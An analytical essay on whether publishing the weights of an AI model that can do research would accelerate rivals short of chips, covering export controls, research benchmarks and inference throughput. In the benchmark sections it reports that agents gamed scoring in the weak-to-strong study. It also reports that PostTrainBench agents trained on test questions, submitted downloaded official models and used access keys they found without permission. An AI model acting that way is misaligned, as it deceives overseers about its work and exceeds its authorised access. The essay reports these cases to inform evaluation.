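# Would releasing a model that can do AI research speed up a rival short of chips?

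## What a released model hands over

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Most of the argument over releasing such models concerns misuse, by criminals who strip out the safeguards or by amateurs who want help with a pathogen. Another worry is that a release could help rival AI developers. Models now do parts of AI research, including writing the code for experiments, running them and analysing the results. If a company published the weights of a model that did this well, a competitor without enough chips to keep up could use it for its own research and might build better models sooner. But running the model and the experiments it proposed would also take chips, so the size of the effect is hard to guess.

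Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, list this effect among the benefits of openness, because researchers with fewer resources can build on existing systems. The quantity to estimate is the same whether the effect is seen as a benefit or a harm.

### Weights, training and experiments

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer sets these weights. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, the developer refines the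 model for particular uses, which takes less computation and a good deal of human labor. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Running a trained model is called inference. Every answer takes chip time, and models that write out their reasoning first take more. Using a model to do research all day would occupy chips the whole time.

Developers also use chips to find better methods. To test a change to the network's design or the mix of training data, for example, a team trains small models with and without the change and compares them. The chip time used for these trials is called experiment compute, and it is separate from the chip time used for the final training run, which produces the model for release. A successful trial adds to algorithmic progress, which means getting the same capability from less computation, or more capability from the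 same amount.

A release normally includes only the weights. Tse and colleagues note that most models called "open source" are only open-weight, since the developer keeps the training pipeline and datasets. They also stress that a company can open a closed model later but cannot recall copies of a model it has released. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a recent example of an open-weight release. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot announced the model on July 16, 2026 and published its weights on July 27, and that independent measures place it within one generation of the leading American models.

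### Who is short of chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips, and of the tools for making them, to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes the rules, explains in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that they exist because large amounts of computing power can train and run models that support military and intelligence work, including weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

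US policy has since both loosened and tightened. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Chinese companies had been renting access abroad to chips they could not buy, and the November rule on remote access restricts this. It requires a license for chips bound for a data center in any country if the data center will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries, including China, are on that list, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

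Huawei, the main Chinese chipmaker, would produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to an analysis cited in Anthropic's *2028* (2026). Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and campaigns for tighter export controls, so its choice of figures deserves some caution. But Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, is much less enthusiastic about export controls and still reports that a lack of compute holds Chinese laboratories back, startups most of all. Chan also points to a lack of money. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

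A rival short of chips can still have some. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) cite data from their firm, SemiAnalysis, showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China anyway. A developer with no chips could do almost nothing with a released model, so the interesting cases are developers with some chips but not enough.

A rival here is any capable AI developer with far fewer chips than the leader, meaning the developer with the most chips and the strongest models. Chinese laboratories are one kind. A smaller Western laboratory can buy chips legally but cannot afford many. A state project may want to work in secret on its own machines, which rules out a model that an American company hosts and monitors. Who gains from a release depends on who releases the model. Moonshot already had K3, so publishing it gave the model to other Chinese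 companies, Western startups and every interested government. If an American company released a stronger model, all of these would get it, and so would Moonshot.

### Compute, labor and insight

A release can pass on three different things, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

Embodied compute is the computation already used to train a model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes weights as the product of "a very resource-intensive training process", and whoever downloads them gets the result without having to run that process. For a developer that cannot buy the chips, downloading the weights comes close to importing what the chips made. American regulators once wrote a version of this idea into a rule. As the law firm Perkins Coie explained in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule required a license to export closed weights trained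 with more than 10²⁶ operations, on the reasoning that training compute is a fair proxy for a model's performance. It exempted open weights. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

The compute embodied in a released model is fixed at release, and the new owner cannot reuse it to train something else. Suppose a developer trains a model on 50,000 chips for three months and publishes it. A laboratory that downloads the model can fine-tune it or train a smaller model on its outputs, but does not gain 50,000 chips to test its own ideas next quarter. The advantage of having the model shrinks as other developers release better ones.

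Research labor is the work of coding, running and analysing experiments, whether people or models do it. It behaves differently because a model supplies it only while running. A rival that downloads the model can run as many artificial researchers as its chips can hold, for as long as it keeps the chips on that job. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*, written when US controls aimed mainly at training hardware and still let inference-capable chips through, argued that the controls targeted the wrong chips, because the chips that run models would matter more if AI systems were going to automate research. The rival could also use many of the chips that run the researchers for experiments instead, so an hour of research labor may mean an hour less of testing.

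A release can also pass on insight, meaning knowledge of which methods work and judgment about what to try next. Some of this is shared in writing, and Chan notes that many Chinese companies publish detailed technical reports alongside their weights. In one example Chan gives, DeepSeek designed a form of attention (the mechanism by which a model picks out the relevant parts of its input) that needs less computation, and Z.ai and other Chinese laboratories adopted it. Adopting such a method lets a laboratory do the same work with fewer chips.

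The file itself also contains some of the insight. Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, notes that a release reveals the model's architecture, and that outsiders might infer the mix of training data from the scores the model assigns to different pieces of text. Greenblatt does not think this is decisive now, because most AI companies leak their methods anyway. A model trained on a great deal of research may also have learned to judge which experiments are worth running. The rival can use that judgment only by running the model, but it may not need to run it much, because one piece of good advice before a large experiment could save more chip time than it uses.

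In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner distinguished sharply between a model's weights and the methods used to develop it. He estimated that better algorithms raise efficiency roughly threefold a year, and that American laboratories' unpublished methods could become worth 10 to 100 times as much compute to whoever stole them. If that is roughly right, knowledge of these methods could matter more than everything else. But it is also what an open-weight release discloses least, since the training recipe is normally not released with the weights.

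### From the download to the race

The same chapter contains an early and very strong form of the claim. Aschenbrenner imagined China stealing the weights of an automated AI researcher just as such systems were about to set off runaway progress. China could then automate its own research at once, even from far behind, and any lead the US had "would vanish." The scenario was about theft, but an open release would also give China the weights.

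Aschenbrenner goes from the file to the vanished lead in a few sentences, and a good deal has to be true in between. Laid out as a chain, the claim has five premises:

1. The model can do useful research. Writing code quickly is not enough if people still have to choose every experiment and catch every error.
2. The rival can run enough copies. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial compute and expertise to serve and fine-tune. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, makes the same point about K3 in particular: effective access begins only when a user has both the weights and whatever else it takes to use them.
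3. The added labor speeds up research even though chips are few. A laboratory whose staff already have more ideas than its cluster can test may gain little from a thousand more researchers with ideas.
4. The rival had no equal substitute. Commey's starting point is that withholding a model delays only those who lack another route to a comparable one. The other routes include stealing weights, training on a hosted model's outputs, buying access through intermediaries and downloading somebody else's release.
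5. The gain matters against the leader. The leader has more chips and runs stronger, unreleased models on its own research, and Anthropic argues that a lead in compute compounds.

Each premise is one step of the estimate, and each step uses the result of the one before. Testing the model shows what share of research work it can do. The rival's chips then limit how much of that work it gets, which can be measured in staff-equivalents. One staff-equivalent is the amount of AI work that matches one human researcher's output over the same period. The next step estimates a rate of progress from the extra staff and the chips left over for experiments. Subtracting the progress the rival would have made anyway gives the counterfactual gain, which is the part due to the release. The last step compares this gain with the leader's own pace.

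Each premise can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and a weak one shrinks the overall effect however strong the others are. The availability of substitutes can weaken a premise. In the baseline of Commey's model, a sophisticated adversary under restriction finds an adequate substitute after about 1.05 years on average. This figure is an assumption in a model of security risks, not a measurement of any laboratory. For a rival in that position, a release would bring the capability forward by about a year, and it would be a mistake to credit the release with everything the rival did with the model after that.

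### The case that weights are not enough

The essayist Scott Alexander denies the claim most bluntly. In a closing note to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on the blog Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, Alexander wrote that, as things turned out, people who have an open model "can use it but not improve upon it". OpenAI's original plan to be open had looked dangerous in 2016, Alexander recalled, because critics, Alexander among them, did not yet know how much computing power would matter. They expected AI to consist of algorithms that could simply leak, in which case anyone with an open model "could be their own frontier lab".

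Taken literally, this is too strong, and it contradicts the same essay's warning that anybody can download a model and retrain it to hack. "Improve" has to mean something like building the next frontier model. On that reading, Alexander denies the third premise, that added labor speeds up research even when chips are scarce. He thinks the holder lacks the compute to turn a working model into a better one, though he doesn't dispute that the model is capable or that anyone can run it.

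This is plainly right for a hobbyist who downloads the model. It is much less obvious for a rival with a trained staff and its own cluster, which was improving its models before the release and will continue to afterward. Ruling out a speed-up for that rival would require showing that research labor cannot usefully substitute for experiments, and the remark, made in a closing note about something else, does not include that argument. The whole estimate is more sensitive to this point than to any other.

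Alexander was also describing the present, whereas the claim is a forecast about unreleased models. Aschenbrenner accepted in 2024 that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe behind it would do little for China, and thought the danger would come when a model could do the research itself. Greenblatt likewise expects open releases to become harmful only later, perhaps once models make algorithmic progress 1.5 times faster. So Alexander can be right about the models people download today even if Aschenbrenner is right about a later one. Past releases don't show which description fits the next model, so anyone judging its release must start with what research that model can do.

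## How to measure what research a model can do

Research involves several kinds of work, and a model can be excellent at one and poor at another. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into the stages of a project: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) from research (deciding which experiments to run and what to make of them).

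For judging a release, it helps to sort the work by how much a person has to decide before the model can start.

| Kind of work | What a person supplies | How testers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | A description of the software or the bug | Automatic checks on the finished code |
| Running a specified experiment | A goal and a way to score it | Score reached in a fixed time, next to a skilled human's |
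| Proposing experiments | An open problem | Progress on the problem, or a judge's comparison of the model's suggestion with a researcher's |
| Choosing directions | Almost nothing | No standard test; staff surveys about who makes the big decisions |

Fewer tests cover the lower rows of the table. Chan and colleagues note that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and largely leave out generating and ranking ideas.

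### Engineering and specified experiments

Engineering is the easiest to test, because code either works or doesn't. The standard test SWE-bench gives a model a real codebase and bug report, then checks its fix with the project's own tests. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and has it reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, models went from low single digits on SWE-bench to near-perfect scores in two years. On CORE-Bench, they went from about 20% in 2024 to near-perfect scores fifteen months later.

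A test is saturated when models score at or near its maximum. It can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one, or show how much harder the work could get before the model failed, so a saturated score is best read as a minimum. METR, an independent group that measures how long a task a model can complete (in hours of human work), has nearly the same problem. It found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the most that METR's tasks could measure.

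Anthropic measures how well each new model carries out specified experiments by giving it the same exercise. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x over the starting code, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview reached about 52x. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

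The 52-fold speed-up is for one program and depends on how slow that program was to begin with. A laboratory that has spent years tuning its training code has much less to gain. The human figure covers a working day at most, so it doesn't show how much speed-up a person could achieve in a week. The exercise does show that a model can do this sort of trial and error far faster than a person once somebody has set the goal and the scoring method.

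Moonshot AI ran a similar test on its open-weight model, K3. According to the launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company gave several models up to 24 hours to speed up kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a chip. The four tasks used Nvidia's H200 and a chip from another vendor. K3 did about as well as Claude Fable 5, a closed Anthropic model, and much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot also says that an early version of K3 did most of the team's own kernel work late in the model's development. These are a developer's claims about its own product. The skill matters a great deal to a rival short of chips because faster kernels get more work out of the same hardware.

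### Proposing experiments

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which models had to come up with the ideas as well. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave an open problem in AI safety to a team of agents, meaning models that work on a computer by themselves, running programs and reacting to the results. In the problem, a weak model labels training examples, sometimes wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels. It stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems smarter than they are. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

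gap recovered = (strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) ÷ (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if the model does as well as it would after training on correct answers.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods on a dataset about which of two chat replies people prefer. Their best result was 0.23. Then nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem for five days. Each had an isolated workspace and shared findings on a forum. The agents reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

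The comparison was uneven because two people can work perhaps a hundred hours in a week, and these two were tuning existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. One method the agents invented kept only the training examples whose labels fitted the way the strong model itself grouped similar texts, and it recovered 0.75 of the gap. Wen and colleagues say they had expected many of the agents' successful directions to fail.

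But people mattered more than the headline suggests. They chose the problem, built the scoring, and gave each agent a different starting direction. When the researchers didn't assign different directions, the agents converged on a few ideas and progressed more slowly. A rival that runs a hundred copies of a model should therefore not expect a hundred times as many ideas.

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On a mathematics version of the task, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right. On a coding version, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be correct. Wen and colleagues tried limiting how often agents could submit answers for scoring, but this suppressed the tricks only when the limit was around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Somebody therefore has to check how an agent got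 a high score before counting the result as research.

The results also transferred poorly to other settings. The best method worked on both the mathematics and coding datasets, but another worked only on mathematics. The team then tried one of the top methods on Anthropic's production training system, with Claude Sonnet 4. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that they applied it poorly, and they had tried only one simple way of drawing out the larger model's judgments. Still, the production result is the most worrying one in the study for a rival short of chips. All the discoveries came from a model with 4 billion parameters, on which a training run took under two hours, and the rival lacks the chips for the larger trials needed to find out which ones work at full size.

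Anthropic has also tested research judgment one step at a time. It found 129 moments in real work sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher took an unproductive detour. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that moment and had them suggest a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the human's was better. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

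The human's choice could have been better in every one of those moments, so 64% is the model's win rate against choices already known to be flawed. The test doesn't measure how often the model would have derailed a session that was going well. With 129 cases, chance alone could also move the figure by about eight points either way. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than the 64% itself, because both models faced the same situations.

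No comparable experiment measures how well models choose research directions. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. That result is useful, but the systems were choosing between ideas somebody had already written down. Anthropic, which has a commercial incentive to present Claude as capable, reports that large gaps persist when Claude has to choose the goals, and that people still have the advantage in research taste.

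### What open-weight models score

The weak-to-strong study, the training-speed exercise and the next-step test all used Claude models, which nobody outside Anthropic can download. PostTrainBench is currently the most useful test for comparing open and closed models on research.

*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests agents on a small version of a job that every AI developer does. The agent gets a base model, which has been through pre-training only, and has ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip to raise the model's score on a particular test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the agent gets no starter code or human help and chooses its own data and training method. There are 28 tasks, which pair each of four base models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, with each of seven tests covering mathematics, science, coding, use of software tools, medical questions and writing. The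 final score is a weighted average. The untouched base models get about 7.5, and the versions that their makers post-trained get 51.1.

PostTrainBench sets a goal and lets the model choose the method, so it tests a skill between running a specified experiment and proposing one. It also fixes the chip time, so a model scores better by using scarce hardware well, which is what a rival short of chips would want a model to do.

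The 51.1 is only a rough human baseline, because the makers had far more compute and were building general assistants, whereas an agent can train for one test and neglect everything else. Agents sometimes win that way. In the conference version of *PostTrainBench*, an agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought one base model to 89% on a test of tool use, against 67% for the official version. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading the finished official model and submitting it, or using access keys they had come across to generate training data without permission.

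When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2. Open-weight models have since passed that. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a November paper from Chinese universities and Alibaba, reports 31.96 for Kimi K3 and 31.70 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, compared with 32.90 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 36.23 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and got 36.36, compared with 27.80 for GPT-5.5 under the same conditions. Some closed models do better, such as Fable 5, which scored 41.8 according to *Import AI 468*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Clark.

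On this task, the best open models are roughly level with several closed models from mid-2026. They also outscore Opus 4.6, the model that ran the weak-to-strong study. The comparison is loose, because the benchmark's rules against cheating became stricter in July, and skill at post-training may not carry over to an unsolved problem. Even so, an open model might be able to repeat that study.

Small differences in these scores mean little. *TrainExplorer* gives the official result for Opus 4.8 as 32.90, while Gao and colleagues' paper gives 33.84. Moonshot reported 36.6 for K3 at launch, almost five points above the figure in *TrainExplorer*. The stricter rules may explain part of the gap, since the official scores that Moonshot quoted for GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were also higher than the current ones. Moonshot's table also includes a second research test, MLS Bench Lite, on which K3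 scored 48.3, Fable 5 49.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol 46.2.

Averages can also hide a single weakness. K3 scored 9.67 on the tool-use test and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.38, but K3 was ahead on four of the other six tests. Without the tool-use test, K3 would have the higher average. A competent laboratory would notice a weakness like this and fix it in its own copy.

Few independent tests measure how well open models do research. Epoch AI takes its PostTrainBench figures from the public leaderboard and doesn't run the test itself. METR does not appear to have published a test of Kimi K3. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, reports two key findings on GLM-5.2: its overall ability is similar to that of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, and its hacking ability is similar to that of Opus 4.6. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute also examined K3 together, and the results that The Decoder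 reported were again about hacking.

The scores also go out of date quickly. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October, but *TrainExplorer*'s November comparison still stops at K3. According to Maier (2026), *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the newer model has had substantially more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It would probably score higher than K3.

### Testing the model a rival would really use

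A rival doesn't have to use a model as it comes. It can fine-tune the weights, and it can put the model inside a better agent framework, the software that supplies tools, memory and a way of organizing the work. GLM-5.2 has had several different PostTrainBench scores without any change to its weights:

| How testers ran GLM-5.2 | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex framework with added guidance, on a weaker chip | 29.52 | Gao and colleagues |
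| Anthropic's Claude Code framework | 31.70 | *TrainExplorer* |
| Earlier official result, before the rules changed | 34.3 | Moonshot AI |
| A framework built for post-training research | 39.02 | *TrainExplorer* |
| A variant of the benchmark with far more chip time | 42.7 | Clark |

The score of 39.02 comes from the framework that gives *TrainExplorer* its name. A planning agent starts by picking promising methods from a library of more than 300 research papers. Then one agent proposes a change, another writes the code and a third compares the results with the previous run. They change only one component at a time, which makes it clear what helped. Under Claude Code, an agent switched to a different training method or data source in about 9% of successive runs and otherwise kept adjusting its first idea. In the new framework, it switched in 37.5%. When the researchers removed the planning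 stage, the score on one base model fell by 5.3 points, and when they let the agents change several components at once, it fell by 3.6.

Closed models also gain from a good framework. Clark reports that Locus, a framework from the startup Intology, raised Claude Opus 5's score from 34.1 to 44.7, and that the benchmark's authors verified the result. A good framework thus adds about seven to ten points, more than the gap between K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Wen and colleagues found that workflows prescribed by humans often made their agents worse, so a tester should try several frameworks and keep the best result.

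The 42.7 is harder to compare with the other scores because Intology's variant seems to use only one of the four base models. But the variant does show that a time limit can hide how well a system does with more compute. Locus scored 51.6 on it with more than 4,000 hours of H100 time, and beat the official version of that base model. A standard run through all 28 tasks allows 280 hours. Even a rival short of chips could find 4,000 hours, which is less than two days on 100 chips.

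Fine-tuning can matter even more than the framework, at least for small models. Gao and colleagues, who work at three Chinese universities and ByteDance, built 281 practice tasks, mostly from published research, and had stronger models attempt them. They kept 324 good sessions and trained two of Alibaba's open Qwen models to imitate them. This raised the larger model's score on PostTrainBench from 13.08 to 29.95, slightly above GPT-5.5 in the same set-up. That model has 35 billion parameters.

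Part of the gain came from the model learning to complete training runs, which it did in only 15 of the 28 tasks before fine-tuning and in all 28 afterwards. A model like K3 that already completes its runs has less to learn. The practice tasks also closely resembled the benchmark, so some of the gain may not carry over to other research. Still, it would be surprising if a rival with months to work on a released model got nothing from it.

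The score also depends on how well the tester fine-tunes the model. Gao and colleagues used two filters on their practice sessions, one to remove those with bad working habits and one to remove those that produced no measurable improvement. On PostTrainBench-Lite, a shorter version of the test, the model scored 53.29 with both filters and 30.66 or 26.13 with only one, depending on which was used. A developer that fine-tuned carelessly before a release could miss nearly half of the score a careful rival would get.

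Some developers now test fine-tuned versions of their models before publishing the weights, but for other dangers. Before the startup Thinking Machines released its Inkling model, it trained variants to comply with harmful requests and tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Clark, the variants added nothing beyond what existing open models could do. Maier reports that Moonshot measured how well K3.1 Pro could write working exploits and reduced that ability before releasing the weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company did this by cutting hacking data. Neither company is known to have done anything comparable for AI research.

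A useful pre-release test would have to train the model for skill, as Gao and colleagues did, because a rival would do so too. The Thinking Machines fine-tuning removed refusals, which is the right test for weapons, because CAISI warns that people who host an open model themselves can get around its safeguards. But models don't normally refuse to do machine-learning research, so copying that method would not be enough.

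The test would be cheap to run. OpenAI introduced PostTrainBench-Lite in the safety document for GPT-5.6, a closed model. It has 12 tasks of five hours each, so one pass takes 60 hours of chip time. Running the agent adds to the cost. The fine-tuning would cost more than the test, but very little compared with originally training the model.

### From scores to a share of the work

The next step of the estimate needs to know how much of a laboratory's research the model could take over. No benchmark gives this directly, and a score of 32 on PostTrainBench does not mean 32% of a researcher's job. One way to get there is to list how the staff spend their hours and estimate, for each kind of work, what part the model could do to an acceptable standard. The numbers here are invented to show the method:

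| Kind of work | Share of staff hours | Part the model can do | Share of all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 45% | 80% | 36% |
| Running specified experiments | 30% | 70% | 21% |
| Proposing experiments | 15% | 20% | 3% |
| Choosing directions | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 60% |

People still do the other 40% of the work. If research needs these kinds of work in fixed proportions, the same staff can do at most 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times as much research, however many copies of the model they run. If the model became perfect at engineering and at running specified experiments, its share would rise to 78% and the limit to about 4.5 times. To go much beyond that, the model would have to propose experiments and choose directions, and the evidence for those abilities is the weakest. A jump from 3x to 52x on a well-defined task can therefore change the estimate very little.

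The fixed proportions are an assumption. A laboratory could get past the limit, with some loss of quality, by shifting toward research that suits the model, such as trying hundreds of small variations on a known method. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from incremental work of this kind. If that is right, the limit is looser than it appears in the table.

The main concern is the third column, the part the model can do. Benchmarks tend to overstate it because real projects have vaguer goals, last longer and depend on other people's work, as Chan and colleagues point out. Testing the model with a poor framework or a short time limit understates it. Chan and colleagues recommend comparing people alone, models alone and mixed teams on the same research tasks. They rate this as moderately feasible because it requires recruiting skilled researchers and designing rules for how they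 work with the model. A developer about to release a model could run a smaller version of this comparison with its own staff, using tasks from projects it has already finished. It should count time spent checking the model's results as human work, because those hours come from the same experienced researchers who choose the research directions.

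## How many AI researchers a rival's chips can run

How much research labor a rival gets from a downloaded model depends on how much text its chips can process. Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and the calculation counts these:

staff-equivalents = (tokens per second per chip × chips assigned × seconds of running time) ÷ tokens the model needs to match one researcher's output over the same period

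If 100 chips each process 5,000 tokens per second continuously for a week, they process about 300 billion tokens in total. If the model needs a billion tokens to do one researcher's work for a week, the chips can do the work of about 300 researchers.

Hardware tests measure the speed of the newest chips fairly well, but the number of tokens needed to match a researcher's output is mostly guesswork.

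### Tokens per second

The number of tokens a chip can process per second depends on the model it runs. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means most of its network is divided into 896 blocks, called experts, and each token uses only 16 of them. Each active parameter takes roughly two operations per token, so K3 needs about as much arithmetic as an ordinary model one twenty-seventh its size.

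K3 saves no memory this way, because the next token may need any of the experts and the chips must hold them all. At four bits each, its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes. The actual file is 1.56 terabytes, and Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) gives the same size for the newer K3.1 Pro. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, K3 barely fits on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs 16 of the slightly older B200. A laboratory with only four B300s could not run it.

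The number of agents a rival can run also depends heavily on batch size, which is how many conversations a group of chips handles at once. While a model writes, its chips spend much of their time reading weights from memory. With a larger batch, each read serves more conversations, so the chips process more tokens in total, but each agent gets its answers more slowly. Each conversation also needs its own memory, which limits the batch size.

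SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* (2026) reports 6,083 tokens per second per B300 when each user receives 50 tokens per second. Morph's *InferenceX, explained*, which draws on the same tests, gives 4,051 when each user receives 100 and 2,075 when each receives 150. Running each agent three times as fast therefore cuts a chip's total output by about two-thirds. A rival would get the most labor by running many slow agents, but projects in which every step depends on the last would take longer. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) assumes 1,000 tokens per second for each automated researcher. The highest speed vLLM reports for K3 is 370 tokens per second, with 16 chips serving a single user.

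Fast links between chips also matter, because a model spread over many chips must pass results between them for every token. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 joins 72 chips in one rack with fast links, and SemiAnalysis measured 8,047 tokens per second per chip on it, 32% more than on the B300. Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on 64 or more chips joined this way. A rival that acquired its servers a few at a time may have enough chips but lack the links to join them.

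Older chips do far worse. The H200 is the most relevant, since the US now considers its sale to China case by case. SemiAnalysis tried 35 configurations for *Running Kimi K3 on H200* (2026) and lists no result at 30 tokens per second per user or faster. The firm Artificial Analysis compared chips on another large open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, by counting how many coding agents a system could serve at an acceptable speed. It found 21,053 agents per megawatt on the B300 and 2,594 on the H200, according to Vaughan's *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026).

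That is an eightfold difference for the same power, and a B300 can draw about twice the power of an H200, so the difference per chip may be sixteenfold. If the same ratio holds for K3, an H200 might produce around 400 tokens per second. This is a rough guess and may be too low. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) cautions that Nvidia tuned the B300 system, while the firm set up the H200 without Nvidia's help, so the H200 may have more room for improvement.

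Moonshot AI's K3 also runs on Huawei's chips. vLLM's instructions for this setup use four Atlas machines with a total of 64 processors, and allow 16 conversations per machine, or one per processor. This is a starting configuration that nobody has tuned for speed.

### Tokens in a researcher's day

*AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the number of tokens per unit of useful work as "a currently poorly measured variable". Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* gets around this problem by comparing the tokens that AI systems process with the tokens a person effectively processes in a day of reading, thinking and writing. The result covers only tasks that AI can already do. The comparison is also imperfect because an agent, unlike a person, more or less rereads the whole project before writing each line.

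In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues recorded how 43 developers used coding agents over about eight months. The agents read 54.9 billion tokens and wrote 187 million, a ratio of nearly 300 to one. At each step, an agent rereads the session so far, including the files it has opened and the results of its commands. Most of this rereading takes little computation because the chips keep intermediate results from earlier computation in a cache, which supplied 95.7% of the input.

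SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* counts both input and output tokens. The median request in its test has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens, so a B300 that processes 6,083 tokens per second on this kind of work writes only about 20 per second. Dividing 6,083 by the number of tokens an AI researcher would write per second overestimates how many researchers the chip can run by a factor of about 300.

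The records Zhu and colleagues collected are a better starting point. An average request to an agent used about 1.4 million tokens in total and took 4.3 minutes. An agent working at this rate for eight hours would use about 150 million tokens. If it got as much done in that time as a researcher does, 150 million tokens would equal one researcher-day.

The rival might get much less research done. In the weak-to-strong study, the agents worked for a total of 800 hours on a problem that two people had worked on for seven days each, or 57 agent-hours per day of human work. At the same rate of token use, matching one day of a researcher's work would take about 1.1 billion tokens. That estimate is probably too high, since the agents got much further than the people and spent some of their hours waiting for training runs.

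The figure could also be lower than 150 million tokens per researcher-day. Moonshot AI describes a case in which K3 reproduced a set of astrophysics results in about two hours, and estimates that an experienced researcher would have needed one to two weeks. At the same token rate as before, that is less than 10 million tokens per researcher-day. But Moonshot chose the example to advertise its model, and a typical research day includes a lot of work on which K3 would look less impressive.

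Giving people and models the same research tasks, and recording the people's hours and the models' tokens, would settle much of this, but few tests do so. METR (2026) notes that most benchmarks of AI research have either no human score or one only for 8 or 40 hours of work. It also thinks agents may do well on toy problems without being able to improve a leading laboratory's highly optimized methods. A researcher-day of work could therefore take many more tokens on a rival's real problems than on any benchmark.

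### Chips and hours to spare

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). OpenAI outspent them by even more. Anthropic's spending has since grown about fourfold a year, reaching nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, almost $40 billion a year, Anthropic would spend in about 16 months what Alibaba plans to invest in three years.

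Chinese factories will not close this gap soon. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei's output will fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027 if both companies keep to their product plans. Anthropic adds that China cannot yet make high-bandwidth memory at scale. A model of K3's size needs a lot of this fast memory, which sits beside the processor. Anthropic also quotes an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington adopted the tighter controls the company is asking for.

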